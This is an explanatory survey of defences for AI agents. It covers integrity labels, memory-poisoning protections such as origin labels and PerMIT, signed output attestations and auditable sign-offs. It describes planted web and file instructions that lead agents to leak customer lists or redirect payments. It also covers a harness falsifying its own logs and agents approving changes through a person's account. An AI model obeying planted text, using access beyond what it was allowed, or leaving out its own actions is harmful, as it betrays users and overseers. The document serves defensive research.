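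SA-CUA's security also depends on the blackouts. It hides everything by default and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted. On 160 test screens, it hid all 6,467 untrusted elements that could have held free text. An earlier method, which hides only what it identifies as untrusted, left 37–44% of such untrusted elements visible on web pages when a model wrote its rules. However, SA-CUA also hid 62–77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote its rules.

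Seip and colleagues chose to treat GitHub as a trusted reference, even though strangers can publish there, because several tasks would otherwise be impossible. An attacker who could manipulate that reference could also influence the expectation. The system also doesn't protect secrets, so the agent might still post private information in public.

A strong model may resist many of these attacks without such a system. On ten tasks that the team considered hard, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two of the attacks, both times sending a confidential sales report to a lookalike address. Ten tasks are too few to show that Opus 5 would resist a persistent attacker.

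### Tasks with nothing to check against

Some tasks have no trusted source for deciding what a check should expect. If a user tells an agent to "follow the instructions on screen", the untrusted text defines the whole task. If the user wants "the Python package discussed in this thread", the thread is the only source for the name. An agent told to buy a laptop that meets some condition may have only the seller's claim that it does.

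Before SA-CUA starts a task, a classifier tries to catch vague requests and send them back to the user, who must describe the needed value but doesn't have to name it. In the experiments, the system automatically replaced each rejected task with a more specific version, so the completion rates don't reflect the trouble of rewriting tasks for real users.

The customer's report that uploads fail on their own office server has the same problem, because the company cannot inspect that server itself. The company can still investigate the report or try to reproduce the fault on a test server. Neither step would do much harm if the report were false, so the company can take either one without endorsing the report first.

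### The cost of strict labels

A common objection to strict labels is that they make agents useless, and it has considerable force for general computer work. Without any attack, SA-CUA completed about half to two-thirds as many OSWorld tasks as the unprotected agent, and slightly more than half as many UCM-B tasks. Many of the failures were on tasks that required acting on information nobody could verify. On successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Its fixed instructions and tool descriptions made up about 73% of its tokens, and caching reduced the overall ratio to 4.2.

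The loss was much smaller on the RedTeamCUA tasks, where the system could usually check values against the user's request. A company could therefore expect a smaller loss in a pipeline whose tasks name or describe the values they need.

CaMeL-CUA's much lower completion rates might suggest that endorsement recovers most of what strict labels cost, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Garby and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison. They ran their own agent, Randori, on 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without permission to endorse:

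| Model | Completed with endorsement | Completed without endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance. But endorsement is a plausible cause, because three of the tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which is impossible without endorsement. CaMeL lost more when its own policy checks were on, falling from 32 to 18 completed runs with GPT-5.2. Randori's policies are looser than CaMeL's, so endorsement alone doesn't explain its better results.

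Randori also resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. The agent's code met LLMbda's rule for endorsement because the planner had written the `endorse` step before the file was read. But nothing compared the account number with an expected one, so the attacker could choose where the money went.

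Garby and colleagues reply that the user authorised this by asking the agent to follow the file. That justifies treating the file as an instruction, but the user presumably meant the original file, not the attacker's version. An SA-CUA-style contact book would have caught the new account number, but it would also have blocked a legitimate bill from a new supplier.

The agent could ask the user to confirm each such payment. Seip and colleagues warn that people who get too many of these requests start approving them without looking. An operator can reduce this risk by having the agent ask only when it has no trusted source for the account number, and by showing the user the number itself instead of the agent's summary of the bill.

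## How agent memory turns untrusted text into trusted notes

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can act on untrusted text long after anyone reviewed it. When the agent stores a note, a reviewer can still check the source page and the task in progress. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the note during another task, usually without the page, and uses it for a purpose nobody anticipated.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of an agent that reads a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves the instruction to memory in its own words. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own note and sends the list.

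The same thing can happen without an attacker. After handling the customer's bug report, the file-transfer company's triage agent might store the note "certificate checks are unnecessary on internal networks". A coding agent working on another product next year would find a company note with no indication that it came from a customer's report.

Checking each note as the agent writes it can often stop notes that are harmful by themselves, according to *MemPoison* (2026), but it misses harm that appears only when an agent retrieves several notes together or when a later event triggers one. For example, "The Leeds server is on an internal network" is harmless alone, but together with the certificate note it gives an agent a reason to skip the check in Leeds. Condensing notes also makes attacks harder to detect. Condensed notes lost the word "unverified" in Hu's experiments, and *Memory Provenance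 Laundering in LLM Agents* points out that they can also lose an attack's suspicious wording but keep its trigger.

### Labels that depend on the channel of arrival

Louck's remedy is to decide what a note may justify at the moment of writing, based only on where the text came from. A monitor outside the language model records one of four origins:

| Origin | What the note may do |
|---|---|
| The user | Justify an action, such as a payment or a change of settings |
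| A trusted tool | Justify an action |
| The agent's own writing | Inform the agent, but not justify an action |
| Outside content, such as web pages and emails | Justify no action, though it may still influence an answer |

The monitor determines the origin from the channel, such as the user's prompt or an authenticated connection to a tool, and never from the text. It therefore still labels a web page that contains "[Bank-confirmed]" as a web page. In tests with forged tags like this one, no attack got past the origin labels, while a language model that judged whether notes looked malicious let 12.9% through.

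An attacker can try to get round the labels by transforming a note. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to note x, and τ any transformation the attacker can bring about without a trusted party's consent. Louck calls a defence non-malleable, a term from Cecchetti and colleagues' work, if for every x and τ

D(τ(x)) ⊑ D(x)

Here "higher" means more trusted, the reverse of the order used earlier for T and U.

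### Three laundering channels and their rules

When an agent summarizes untrusted text, the summary looks like the agent's own work. Under Louck's label rule, described earlier, rewriting text never raises its integrity, so the triage agent's note about certificates stays untrusted.

**A trusted tool that echoes untrusted input.** If the agent passes the customer's bug report through the company's translation tool, the customer's claim comes back from a trusted source. The monitor has no access to the tool's internal workings, so it checks the inputs and marks the output untrusted if any of them is untrusted. For the output to be trusted, the tool must also be on a list of authoritative sources. The company should leave its ticket database off that list because it holds customers' claims.

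**Repeated items that look like corroboration.** An attacker can plant the same claim in several places. Under Louck's rule, untrusted items never corroborate each other. An action that relies on a value from an untrusted note needs two independent trusted sources for that value, such as the company's supplier registry and a confirmation from the bank. Otherwise the user has to approve the exact action. That approval can be used only once, and changing the payee afterwards cancels it.

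### What the machine check covered

Louck described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system changes state, and used the program TLC to explore every state. The model was small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. For defences that rely on a note's content or on records of its derivation, TLC found an attack in which untrusted text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it and then acts on it. With origin labels, none of the 3,270 reachable states broke the security rule.

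Within the same model, TLC also confirmed that no single step leads from a state that meets the safety conditions to one that violates them. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of notes and sessions. All of this assumes that the monitor assigns the right origin.

### Results against other defences

The experiments used eight models from six companies. The figures are percentages:

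| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with two trusted sources | Legitimate actions allowed without asking, no trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Derivation records | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
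| Origin labels | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Stricter settings did not fix the alternatives. When Louck tuned a content judge to allow every legitimate action, it let through 25.9% of laundered attacks. It stopped all of them only when it blocked everything. A stricter version of the derivation records stopped laundering by summary but still let through 74% of the echoes.

The zero attack success rates for origin labels mostly follow from the design, because the benchmark gave the monitor correct labels and the rule refuses any untrusted value that lacks support. A test with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites notes as it stores them, is more informative. Attacks succeeded in 50% of undefended runs but in none of the 96 runs with origin labels, because the monitor kept the labels outside the store.

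In a real deployment, the monitor also has to work out which note a value came from, even if an agent assembles an account number from fragments in several notes, as it might. Louck leaves that problem open. The experiments don't show how often ordinary actions have two trusted sources, so the number of confirmations users would face is unknown.

### When a trusted tool is compromised

If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's connection still authenticates and the monitor labels its output as trusted. Louck relies on the two-source rule to limit the damage, and tested it on three models:

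| Compromised sources | Trusted sources required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% |
| Two in the same domain, counted as two | 2 | 67% |
| Two in the same domain, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% |

In these tests, the compromised tools confirmed a value from an untrusted note. The two-source rule applies only to such values. If a trusted tool supplies the value itself, the agent may act on it without a second source, so one compromised supplier registry could redirect a payment. For risky actions, an operator could require a second source regardless of how the value is labeled.

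### PerMIT's gate

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by treating every tool's output as untrusted. The agent that plans and acts gets only a placeholder for an untrusted note, much like the planner in Seip and colleagues' system, while a separate model searches the store. Before the agent can use the note, a person or a model must accept it at a gate that shows its exact text, its source and the user's instruction. Acceptance creates a trusted copy for one named tool and leaves the original untrusted.

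Jiang and colleagues proved in Lean that stored outside text reaches a sensitive tool only if someone accepted that exact text for that tool. The proof covers a single user and assumes that acceptances are sound. It also doesn't cover combinations, so an agent could send an approved message to a separately approved recipient even if nobody approved sending that message to that recipient.

They tested the gate on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants a note that later makes the agent send private data to the attacker. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the average score on harmless tasks. The first four rows use an ordinary searchable memory:

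| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 86 | 10 / 73 | 80 / 68 | 20 / 99 |
| A-MemGuard (compares reasoning across notes) | 0 / 61 | 15 / 73 | 70 / 66 | 25 / 84 |
| A model audits each note | 0 / 72 | 5 / 72 | 0 / 68 | 0 / 92 |
| Strict information-flow policy | 0 / 47 | 0 / 53 | 0 / 48 | 0 / 67 |
| PerMIT, gate accepts everything | 0 / 97 | 10 / 93 | 10 / 91 | 0 / 89 |
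| PerMIT, the agent's own model decides | 0 / 93 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 91 | 0 / 83 |

At most 10% of attacks got through even when the gate accepted everything, so the deciding models had few left to stop. The zeros in the last row are therefore weak evidence that these models judge well. They wrongly rejected 9–14% of harmless requests.

Jiang and colleagues also caution that the information-flow defence in one of Louck's baselines treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted, so its failures don't show that every deployment of CaMeL or a similar system would fail. Louck states this assumption too, and justifies it by saying that such systems protect a single session. Jiang and colleagues found a different fault in one of their own baselines. With GLM-5 and two other kinds of memory, the strict policy let through 10% of attacks because the benchmark's email search did not update the record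 that the outgoing-mail check used.

### How many endorsements a note needs

PerMIT also lets users share notes. Each acceptance at a gate counts as an endorsement of that exact text for that tool. Each attested identity (an account whose holder an outside service has verified) counts only once per note. After N endorsements, the note becomes "community-confirmed", and other users' agents can use it without a gate.

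If a note needs N endorsements to be promoted and an attacker controls f identities, N must be greater than f, or the attacker could promote it without any other reviewer. False notes can still get through, because honest reviewers can endorse them by mistake. With f = 2 and N = 3, the attacker needs one such mistake.

A rejection by an honest reviewer normally freezes promotion, so a bad note gets through undisputed only if at least N − f honest reviewers all miss the problem. If each catches it with probability at least q, whatever the others did, the chance of this is at most

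(1 − q)^(N − f)

For f = 2 and q = 0.6:

| Endorsements required (N) | Honest mistakes needed | Highest chance of undisputed promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 3 | 6.4% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.07% |

After a rejection, up to 31 reviewers who have not judged the text before decide the dispute. Twenty acceptances clear the note and 12 rejections remove it. This protects good notes from malicious or mistaken rejections, but it gives bad notes a second chance to be accepted. With the same q and one attacker on the panel, the probability that the panel clears a bad note is at most 0.83%. For N = 10, the upper limit across both stages is 0.896%, and a larger quorum cannot bring it below 0.83%.

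That ceiling applies to one attempt, and a reworded note counts as a new item. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts, each at the ceiling, the chance of promoting at least one bad note would be about 59%. PerMIT therefore limits how often each identity may submit notes.

Jiang and colleagues never measured a promotion rate above the ceiling in five billion simulated attempts. The simulated reviewers had a fixed accuracy, so the simulation tests the arithmetic, not whether real reviewers catch 60% of bad notes. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing cut the number of approvals each user had to give by 38%.

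They also had communities of up to 90 agents write and review notes on telephone support problems. None of the 12 planted attacks became community-confirmed. With notes from 90 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score on new tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.80. But it scored 0.88 with the unfiltered notes, so the vote may have removed useful ones. All agents in a community ran on the same model.

### Which approvals count as independent

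The formula assumes that each honest reviewer still has a 60% chance of catching a bad note after the others have missed it. Copies of one model break that assumption. If eight copies always gave the same verdict, all eight would miss a bad note 40% of the time, not 0.07%. Verifying identities stops one attacker from voting many times, but it doesn't solve this problem because 90 verified accounts can all run the same model.

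Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that when reviewers' verdicts were correlated, more bad notes were promoted and more good ones were removed. They recommend drawing reviewers from diverse models and users. The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to use models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. But in tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another (average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). When two judges differed only in the random seed used in training, the second added about a tenth of an independent vote. At the correlation Kohli measured, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes.

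Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. Louck counts two sources as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and no common upstream data. Reviewers who read the same summary don't meet the last condition, even if their models have nothing in common.

Suppose five reviewers approve the certificate note. Three are copies of one model, the fourth is a different model, and all four read the triage agent's summary. The fifth is a program that found the advice in the support desk's own records. A release agent that counts approvals would get five, but the first four reviewers add no evidence that the support desk gave the advice, because they all relied on the customer's sentence. That leaves one trusted source, so under Louck's rule the agent would need a second one, or the user's approval, before acting on the note.

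## Proposals for signed statements about agent outputs

Louck's monitor can label a note correctly because it sits inside the system that stores the note. A company can't watch the channels inside another company's system, so when their agents work together, it has to rely on statements it can check from outside. Three proposals from 2026 describe what such statements might contain. The first covers who released an output, the second covers what each claim in an output is based on, and the third covers what an operator may claim about its agents.

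### Signed outputs and delegations

Suppose the file-transfer company's triage agent sends the ticket to a contractor's coding agent, which returns the patch. If the patch later causes harm, investigators will ask whether the contractor's system released it and whether the company asked for it. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) propose a separate layer of evidence for each question.

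The first layer covers the output. Liu and Yu call the service that hosts an agent a deployer. Before anyone receives the agent's output, the deployer's runtime (the software that runs the agent) computes a digest of it and signs a record containing the digest, the deployer's name, an expiry time and a single-use number. The agent doesn't hold the signing key and can't fill in the record's fields. The recipient recomputes the digest and checks the signature against a list of approved deployers' keys.

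The second layer covers delegation. In the simplest design, each record contains a digest of the previous deployer's record, which reveals whether anyone has removed a step from the middle of the chain. But only the deployer that received the work signs the link, so someone who stole the contractor's key could sign a false record that the file-transfer company had requested a malicious patch. For work that passes between companies, Liu and Yu recommend that both deployers sign the link, so that a thief would need both keys. Each record also includes its depth in the chain, which prevents anyone from presenting a shortened chain as complete. However, the delegating company must be online to sign, and the delegation fails if it doesn't respond.

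A release agent could easily misread the company's signature. The signature covers the whole record, including the digest of the patch, but it means only that the company authorised the delegation, not that anyone there looked at the patch.

Liu and Yu tested the design with three processes on one computer, standing in for separate deployers. In each task, one agent delegated work to another, which called a tool and then had a local language model write the answer. They ran 30 tasks under each of three conditions:

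| Evidence | Valid tasks | Mean time per task | Size of evidence | Link forged with the receiving deployer's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 770.8 ms | – | Nothing to check |
| One signature per link | 30 of 30 | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Two signatures per link | 30 of 30 | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

Two signatures per link added 42.3 ms (5.5%) compared with no evidence. The one-signature version was even slower despite doing less work, so these differences are probably partly due to chance. Issuing and checking the two-signature evidence took about 28 ms, while the model took 681 ms to write its answer. The test left out network delays and the overhead of encrypted connections, which real companies would also face. The forgery was a controlled check of the design, so it gives no estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

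Liu and Yu state that signing outputs "does not prevent prompt injection". If planted text in the ticket leads the contractor's agent to write a malicious patch, the runtime signs the patch and every check passes, much as TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance. A relying party can conclude from the signed statements that the named deployer released exactly these bytes and that the other deployer authorised the delegation. The statements help investigators find the responsible deployer and revoke its key, but only after the harm has occurred.

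### Whether to trust the runtime's own records

Liu and Yu assume that the runtime signs honestly. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how well a harness's protection of its own records works without that assumption. They made a coding harness falsify its records of 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The harness protected each record with a hash chain, in which every entry includes a digest of the one before. The falsified records all passed verification, because the chain shows only that nobody changed a record after the harness wrote it.

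Harnesses also lose information by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one, affected 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

Liu and Yu's output digest is less exposed to this problem than a log, because the recipient has the output and can recompute the digest. But the recipient can't tell whether the runtime released other outputs without signing them, or whether the agent wrote this one.

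Dai and colleagues propose keeping a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passes between the harness and the model, which processes start, and which files change. Comparing the two records detected 64 of 66 alterations in one test, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Language models given only the harness's record did much worse on another set. One detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%.

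Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects more broadly to records that the agent's own side signs, and proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign instead. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. The service that hosts the file-transfer company's source code could sign a receipt for the contractor's patch.

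Neither the agent nor its operator could forge such a receipt. But an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and a dishonest service can sign a false one. *CATP* (2026), which describes signed records of authorisation decisions, acknowledges a similar limit, that its receipts can't independently prove the computer running the agent was honest.

### Typed claims in Pramāṇa

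An agent usually makes claims about its work, for example that the tests passed or that a policy allows the change. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard record for such claims that an auditor can check later. The name comes from Indian philosophy, where it refers to the means of valid knowledge. Each claim has one of four types, depending on what it rests on, and each type has its own `verify()` operation. For an agent that prices insurance, the claims might be:

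| Type | Example | What `verify()` does |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "The applicant's debt is 35% of income" | Fetches the applicant's record and compares the value |
| Inference | "The applicant qualifies for tier 2 pricing", based on debt, credit score and past claims | Applies the named pricing rule to those premises again |
| Analogy | "This application closely resembles an earlier one" | Recalculates the similarity |
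| Citation | "The underwriting policy sets these limits for tier 2" | Fetches the policy, looks for the quoted words and compares the digest |

The result of a check is VERIFIED, REJECTED or UNVERIFIABLE. The record identifies the agent that made the claim and the verifier that checked it. Unless the result is UNVERIFIABLE, the record must also include a digest of the source and a signature. The signature presumably comes from the agent's operator, since the agent's published description declares the signature algorithm. If a check doesn't finish within a stated time, its result is UNVERIFIABLE, so a relying party can tell a missing answer from a pass.

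How much an auditor can rely on a VERIFIED result depends on the type of claim. Anyone who rechecks a measurement or citation against the same source should get the same result. This holds for an inference only if ordinary software applies the rule. If a language model applies it, a second run may give a different answer, and the auditor gets a record of the first answer and its inputs. A VERIFIED analogy can be weaker still, because if the agent doesn't state a similarity score, `verify()` returns VERIFIED for any score the calculation produces, however low. Kadaboina advises regulated companies to reject such results.

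If the coding agent cited the ticket as the source for the support desk's advice, `verify()` would find the customer's sentence there and return VERIFIED. A relying party therefore has to check the source as well as the result. Kadaboina acknowledges that Pramāṇa doesn't prevent someone from citing a fabricated source at an address they control.

The agent also chooses the type of each claim, which can weaken checks that rely on those types. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes an earlier system in which the runtime signs a receipt for every tool call and the model labels its claims with categories from the same philosophical tradition. On a benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls but only 82.3% of inferences presented as facts, and the second check depends partly on the model's own labels. Basu also warns that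 "Fully Verified" means only that a claim matches the tool's output, which may itself be wrong.

### What the Pramāṇa pilot found about model judges

Kadaboina wants repeatable checks to replace model judges where possible, and ran a pilot to test how well model judges work. The pilot used 100 programming problems, each with a reference solution and a faulty copy containing a small change, such as a swapped operator. Groups of three models judged both versions by majority vote. The pilot took 2,275 reviewer calls.

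| Reviewers | Faulty programs caught | Reference solutions flagged as faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 51% |
| Three different Claude models | 98% | 27% |
| Models from three companies | 98% | 47% |

The three copies of Haiku always agreed because Kadaboina had turned off the randomness in their answers, so they provided no more information than one reviewer. The other two groups differed in capability as well as developer. The pilot therefore can't show whether mixing developers helps.

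The false-alarm rate also varied with the source of the problems. The three Claude models flagged 5% of the reference solutions in the HumanEval collection and 41.7% in the MBPP collection. Some of the MBPP solutions had real defects that their tests missed, so some of the flags counted as false alarms were correct. Kadaboina had also chosen the reviewers' instructions using some of the same problems, which may have contributed to the difference.

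Before a company can publish its reviewer's error rates, it has to know which items are faulty, and finding that out takes better tests or a better reviewer. Kadaboina considers this circularity a structural flaw in using one model to judge another.

The pilot's own figures are more favorable to model judges than that conclusion suggests. If 200 of 10,000 patches were bad, a reviewer with the Claude group's rates would pass 4 bad patches and 7,154 good ones, so only about 0.06% of those it passed would be bad. It would also hold up 2,646 good patches, which may be too many for a busy company. However, real faults are often harder to spot than a swapped operator, and the patch that skips the certificate check does what its ticket asks. Kadaboina also says that the pilot does not validate Pramāṇa itself.

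### Six claims that operators make

Operators also make general claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- The policy and its version
- The actions and the period covered
- The records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to get, and who writes them
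- The rule for deciding

"Our agent is safe" fails this test before an auditor opens any record. Zhao applies the definition to six common claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run records that match the documented model, tools and controls |
| "Every external action is logged." | A log that matches an independent record in both directions |
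| "A person approves every external transmission." | A prior approval on an authorisation server, covering each transmission and its details |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy version in force, applied to the records for the previous two claims |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures checked against a reference copy of the log's state that another party holds, plus an independent record of events |
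| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." (Over-privilege means having more permissions than a task needs.) | The version tested, a comparison with a trivial method on each data source, and a repeat run |

Zhao works through the claim about approvals for a firm whose agent emails documents. The auditable version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. A signed-in person must have approved a permission beforehand that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep a separate log. Zhao then considers three invented emails:

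- For the first, all three logs agree, so the email complied. The claim still needs every other email in March to match.
- For the second, the user clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission. This one violation contradicts the whole claim.
- For the third, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Compliance is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record instead of reporting a violation.

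The click didn't count because the policy requires a permission on the server, and only the agent's own interface had recorded the click. But Zhao assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. Agents at Bashi AI approved changes through Manji's account, so an auditor using this method would wrongly attribute all 71 of those approvals to Manji. The firm's claim should therefore also state that only people can use the approving accounts, and name a record that would show it.

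Suppose an agent's signed log is claimed to be complete. Its signature verifies and it lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

Zhao proves that signatures can't show whether such a log is complete. Consider two possible histories. In the first, the agent sent three approved emails in March. In the second, it also sent a fourth, unapproved email and left it out of the log. The signed log is identical in both, so any rule based only on that log must give the same result. If the result is that every email was approved, it is wrong in the second history. Only a record outside the agent's control, such as the gateway's, can distinguish the two. Even with that record, an auditor can detect tampering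 but can't establish that the log is tamper-proof.

In Zhao's method, the claim is a worksheet that the operator fills in. The authorisation server signs its permissions and the agent's side may sign its log, but the method adds no new signature. A relying party may conclude that the agent met a stated policy over a stated period, that it didn't, or that the records are insufficient to tell. Zhao did not test the method on a real deployment.

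### OpenFab and AI-written code

OpenFab is an experimental open-source project that attaches signed build and review records to AI-written code. According to the TODO Group, a forum for organisations' open source offices, OpenFab turns a request into a specification with criteria that software can check, writes the code and runs the checks. If they pass, it signs a record of the process, using in-toto, SLSA and other tools. A set number of people from a larger group must then approve the change, so an agent can't merge its own work. The signed records stay with the code when it moves to another host.

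The criteria come from the same request as the code. If OpenFab started from the customer's ticket, its criteria would probably require uploads to succeed despite the rejected certificate, and the harmful patch would pass unless the people approving it noticed the problem.

The TODO Group also notes that the same prompt can produce different code each time. Verifiers therefore usually can't check the step from prompt to source code by rebuilding the code independently, and have to rely on the signed record of the process instead.

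### Who, how and whether it is right

The proposals cover different parts of what a release agent might want to know:

| Proposal | Who produced the output | How it was produced | Whether it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yu | The deployer that released it | Only who delegated to whom | No |
| Kadaboina | The agent that made each claim | The sources, premises and rules the agent gives | Only whether a claim passes the check for its type |
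| Zhao | Only if the claim requires it | Whether actions met a stated policy | Only where a policy defines "right" and records can test it |
| OpenFab | The identities recorded in the workflow | The workflow, checks and approvals | Only whether the code passed its checks |

A full account of how an agent produced an output is not a reason to believe the output. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an agent's output from what supports it, and notes that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The customer's sentence about the support desk likewise influenced the patch without supporting it.

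With all four proposals in place, the release agent could verify that the contractor's system released the patch, that the company requested it, that the patch passed its tests and that the required people approved it. It still could not verify whether the support desk gave the advice.

### Adoption so far

The evidence for these proposals comes from prototypes and constructed cases, and signed records of agents' work appear to be rare. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records protected against tampering. They selected the works by following citations, so they may have missed some. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the runtime. Three keep a log that the runtime writes itself, and the other 13 keep no such log.

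Figuera reports that no service has adopted Sello, and explains that a service has little reason to issue receipts that benefit someone else. Pramāṇa requires less of other parties because it extends two existing protocols, one for messages between agents and one for calls to tools. Tools that don't support it ignore the extra data, so companies can introduce it gradually. But an agent that ignores the data will also ignore a REJECTED result.

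Regulation may give operators a stronger reason to adopt signed statements. According to Zhao, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Kadaboina argues that regulators in several fields already expect records that an auditor can check again. It is an open legal question whether they would accept a record of a language model's answer when a second run might give a different one.

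## Writing a sign-off with scope, conditions and an expiry date

The file-transfer company runs both the reviewer model that issues the sign-off and the release agent that relies on it. It can therefore replace the bare "approved" with a record that software can check, without waiting for other companies to adopt a standard.

It should also take the publishing credentials away from the release agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an agent should do no more than collect signed evidence for a risky action. A separate program checks the evidence against fixed rules and refuses the action by default. In the file-transfer example, the release agent submits a patch with its sign-off to this program, the release gate, which publishes the patch or holds it.

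### The record

The sign-off below combines fields that each address a problem from an earlier case. No organisation uses it in this form, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The counts and dates are examples.

| Field | Entry for the patch | Case behind the field |
|---|---|---|
| Status | HOLD until every condition is true | The ignored precondition at Bashi AI |
| Exact item | Digest of the revision that contains the patch | SLSA's verification summary |
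| Property checked | MODEL_REVIEWED_AGAINST_TICKET | cargo-vet's named criteria |
| Policy | Patch review policy, version 7, with its digest | SLSA's verification summary |
| Reviewer | The patch reviewer, with the versions of its model, instructions, tools and harness | SLSA's verification summary |
| Evidence seen | Patch (U), ticket (U), test results (U), each with a digest | Integrity labels and agent memory |
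| Not examined | The bug report, the support desk's guidance, the dependencies | The Linux kernel's rule on unfinished checks |
| Who decided | The reviewer model, with no person involved | The 71 approvals at Bashi AI |
| Permitted use | One release of the file-transfer program | SLSA's rule that an approval applies to one context |
| Conditions | Three, listed below | The ignored precondition at Bashi AI |
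| Measured error rate | Passed 40 of 200 bad patches and 1,900 of 2,000 good ones in the October 2026 set of planted faults, which contained no deliberate attacks | Auto-review's test results |
| Expiry | Seven days after the verdict | cargo-vet's end dates |
| Revocation address | The company's sign-off status service | Apple's revocation tickets |

The status is HOLD because some software will check only for a pass. That software would ignore the company's conditions if they were extra fields in SLSA's *verification summary*. The company should give its record its own predicate type, so that software built for another format can't accept it.

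The reviewer entry lists versions because a complete record of authorisations can still omit them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) follows a support agent's email through an identity check, a policy decision and a signed log, and acknowledges that every step would run identically if someone had replaced one of the agent's dependencies the day before.

A program can compare the versions with an approved list before the review starts. In a simulation, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved ones and blocks the agent from running if any differ. But if an outside provider hosts the model, the company may be able to check only the version name that the provider reports.

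All the evidence is labeled U. That includes the test results, because the patch's own code ran during the tests and could have affected them. The harness labels each item by its source, as in Louck's design.

The "not examined" entry shouldn't depend on the model remembering what it skipped. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, measures how completely a system records the events it is supposed to record:

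C = M / N

Here N is the number of expected events and M is the number for which the system has a valid record. The company can adapt this to reviews. If its policy lists six items for a reviewer to see and the harness supplied three, C is 0.5 and the other three go under "not examined". N has to come from the policy, because counting only the items in the harness's log would leave out the missing ones and give every review a score of 1. C shows only what the model received, and the model may have made little use of some of it.

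The permitted use is narrow so that nobody can apply the verdict to another product. Similarly, a user who overrides an Auto-review denial in OpenAI's Codex approves only that exact action, for one retry in the same context.

### Conditions a machine can test

A condition in the record must be one a program can evaluate as true or false, unlike the engineer's precondition at Bashi AI. For example, "a security engineer has approved this digest" qualifies, but "the patch must be safe on internal networks" doesn't.

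Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied what else a condition needs to survive a handoff. In their experiments, a reviewer model correctly identified an obstacle, such as a missing approval. Another model wrote a handoff, and a third read it and chose an action. Many handoffs still mentioned the obstacle but no longer presented it as a reason to stop. One described a missing approval as a formality.

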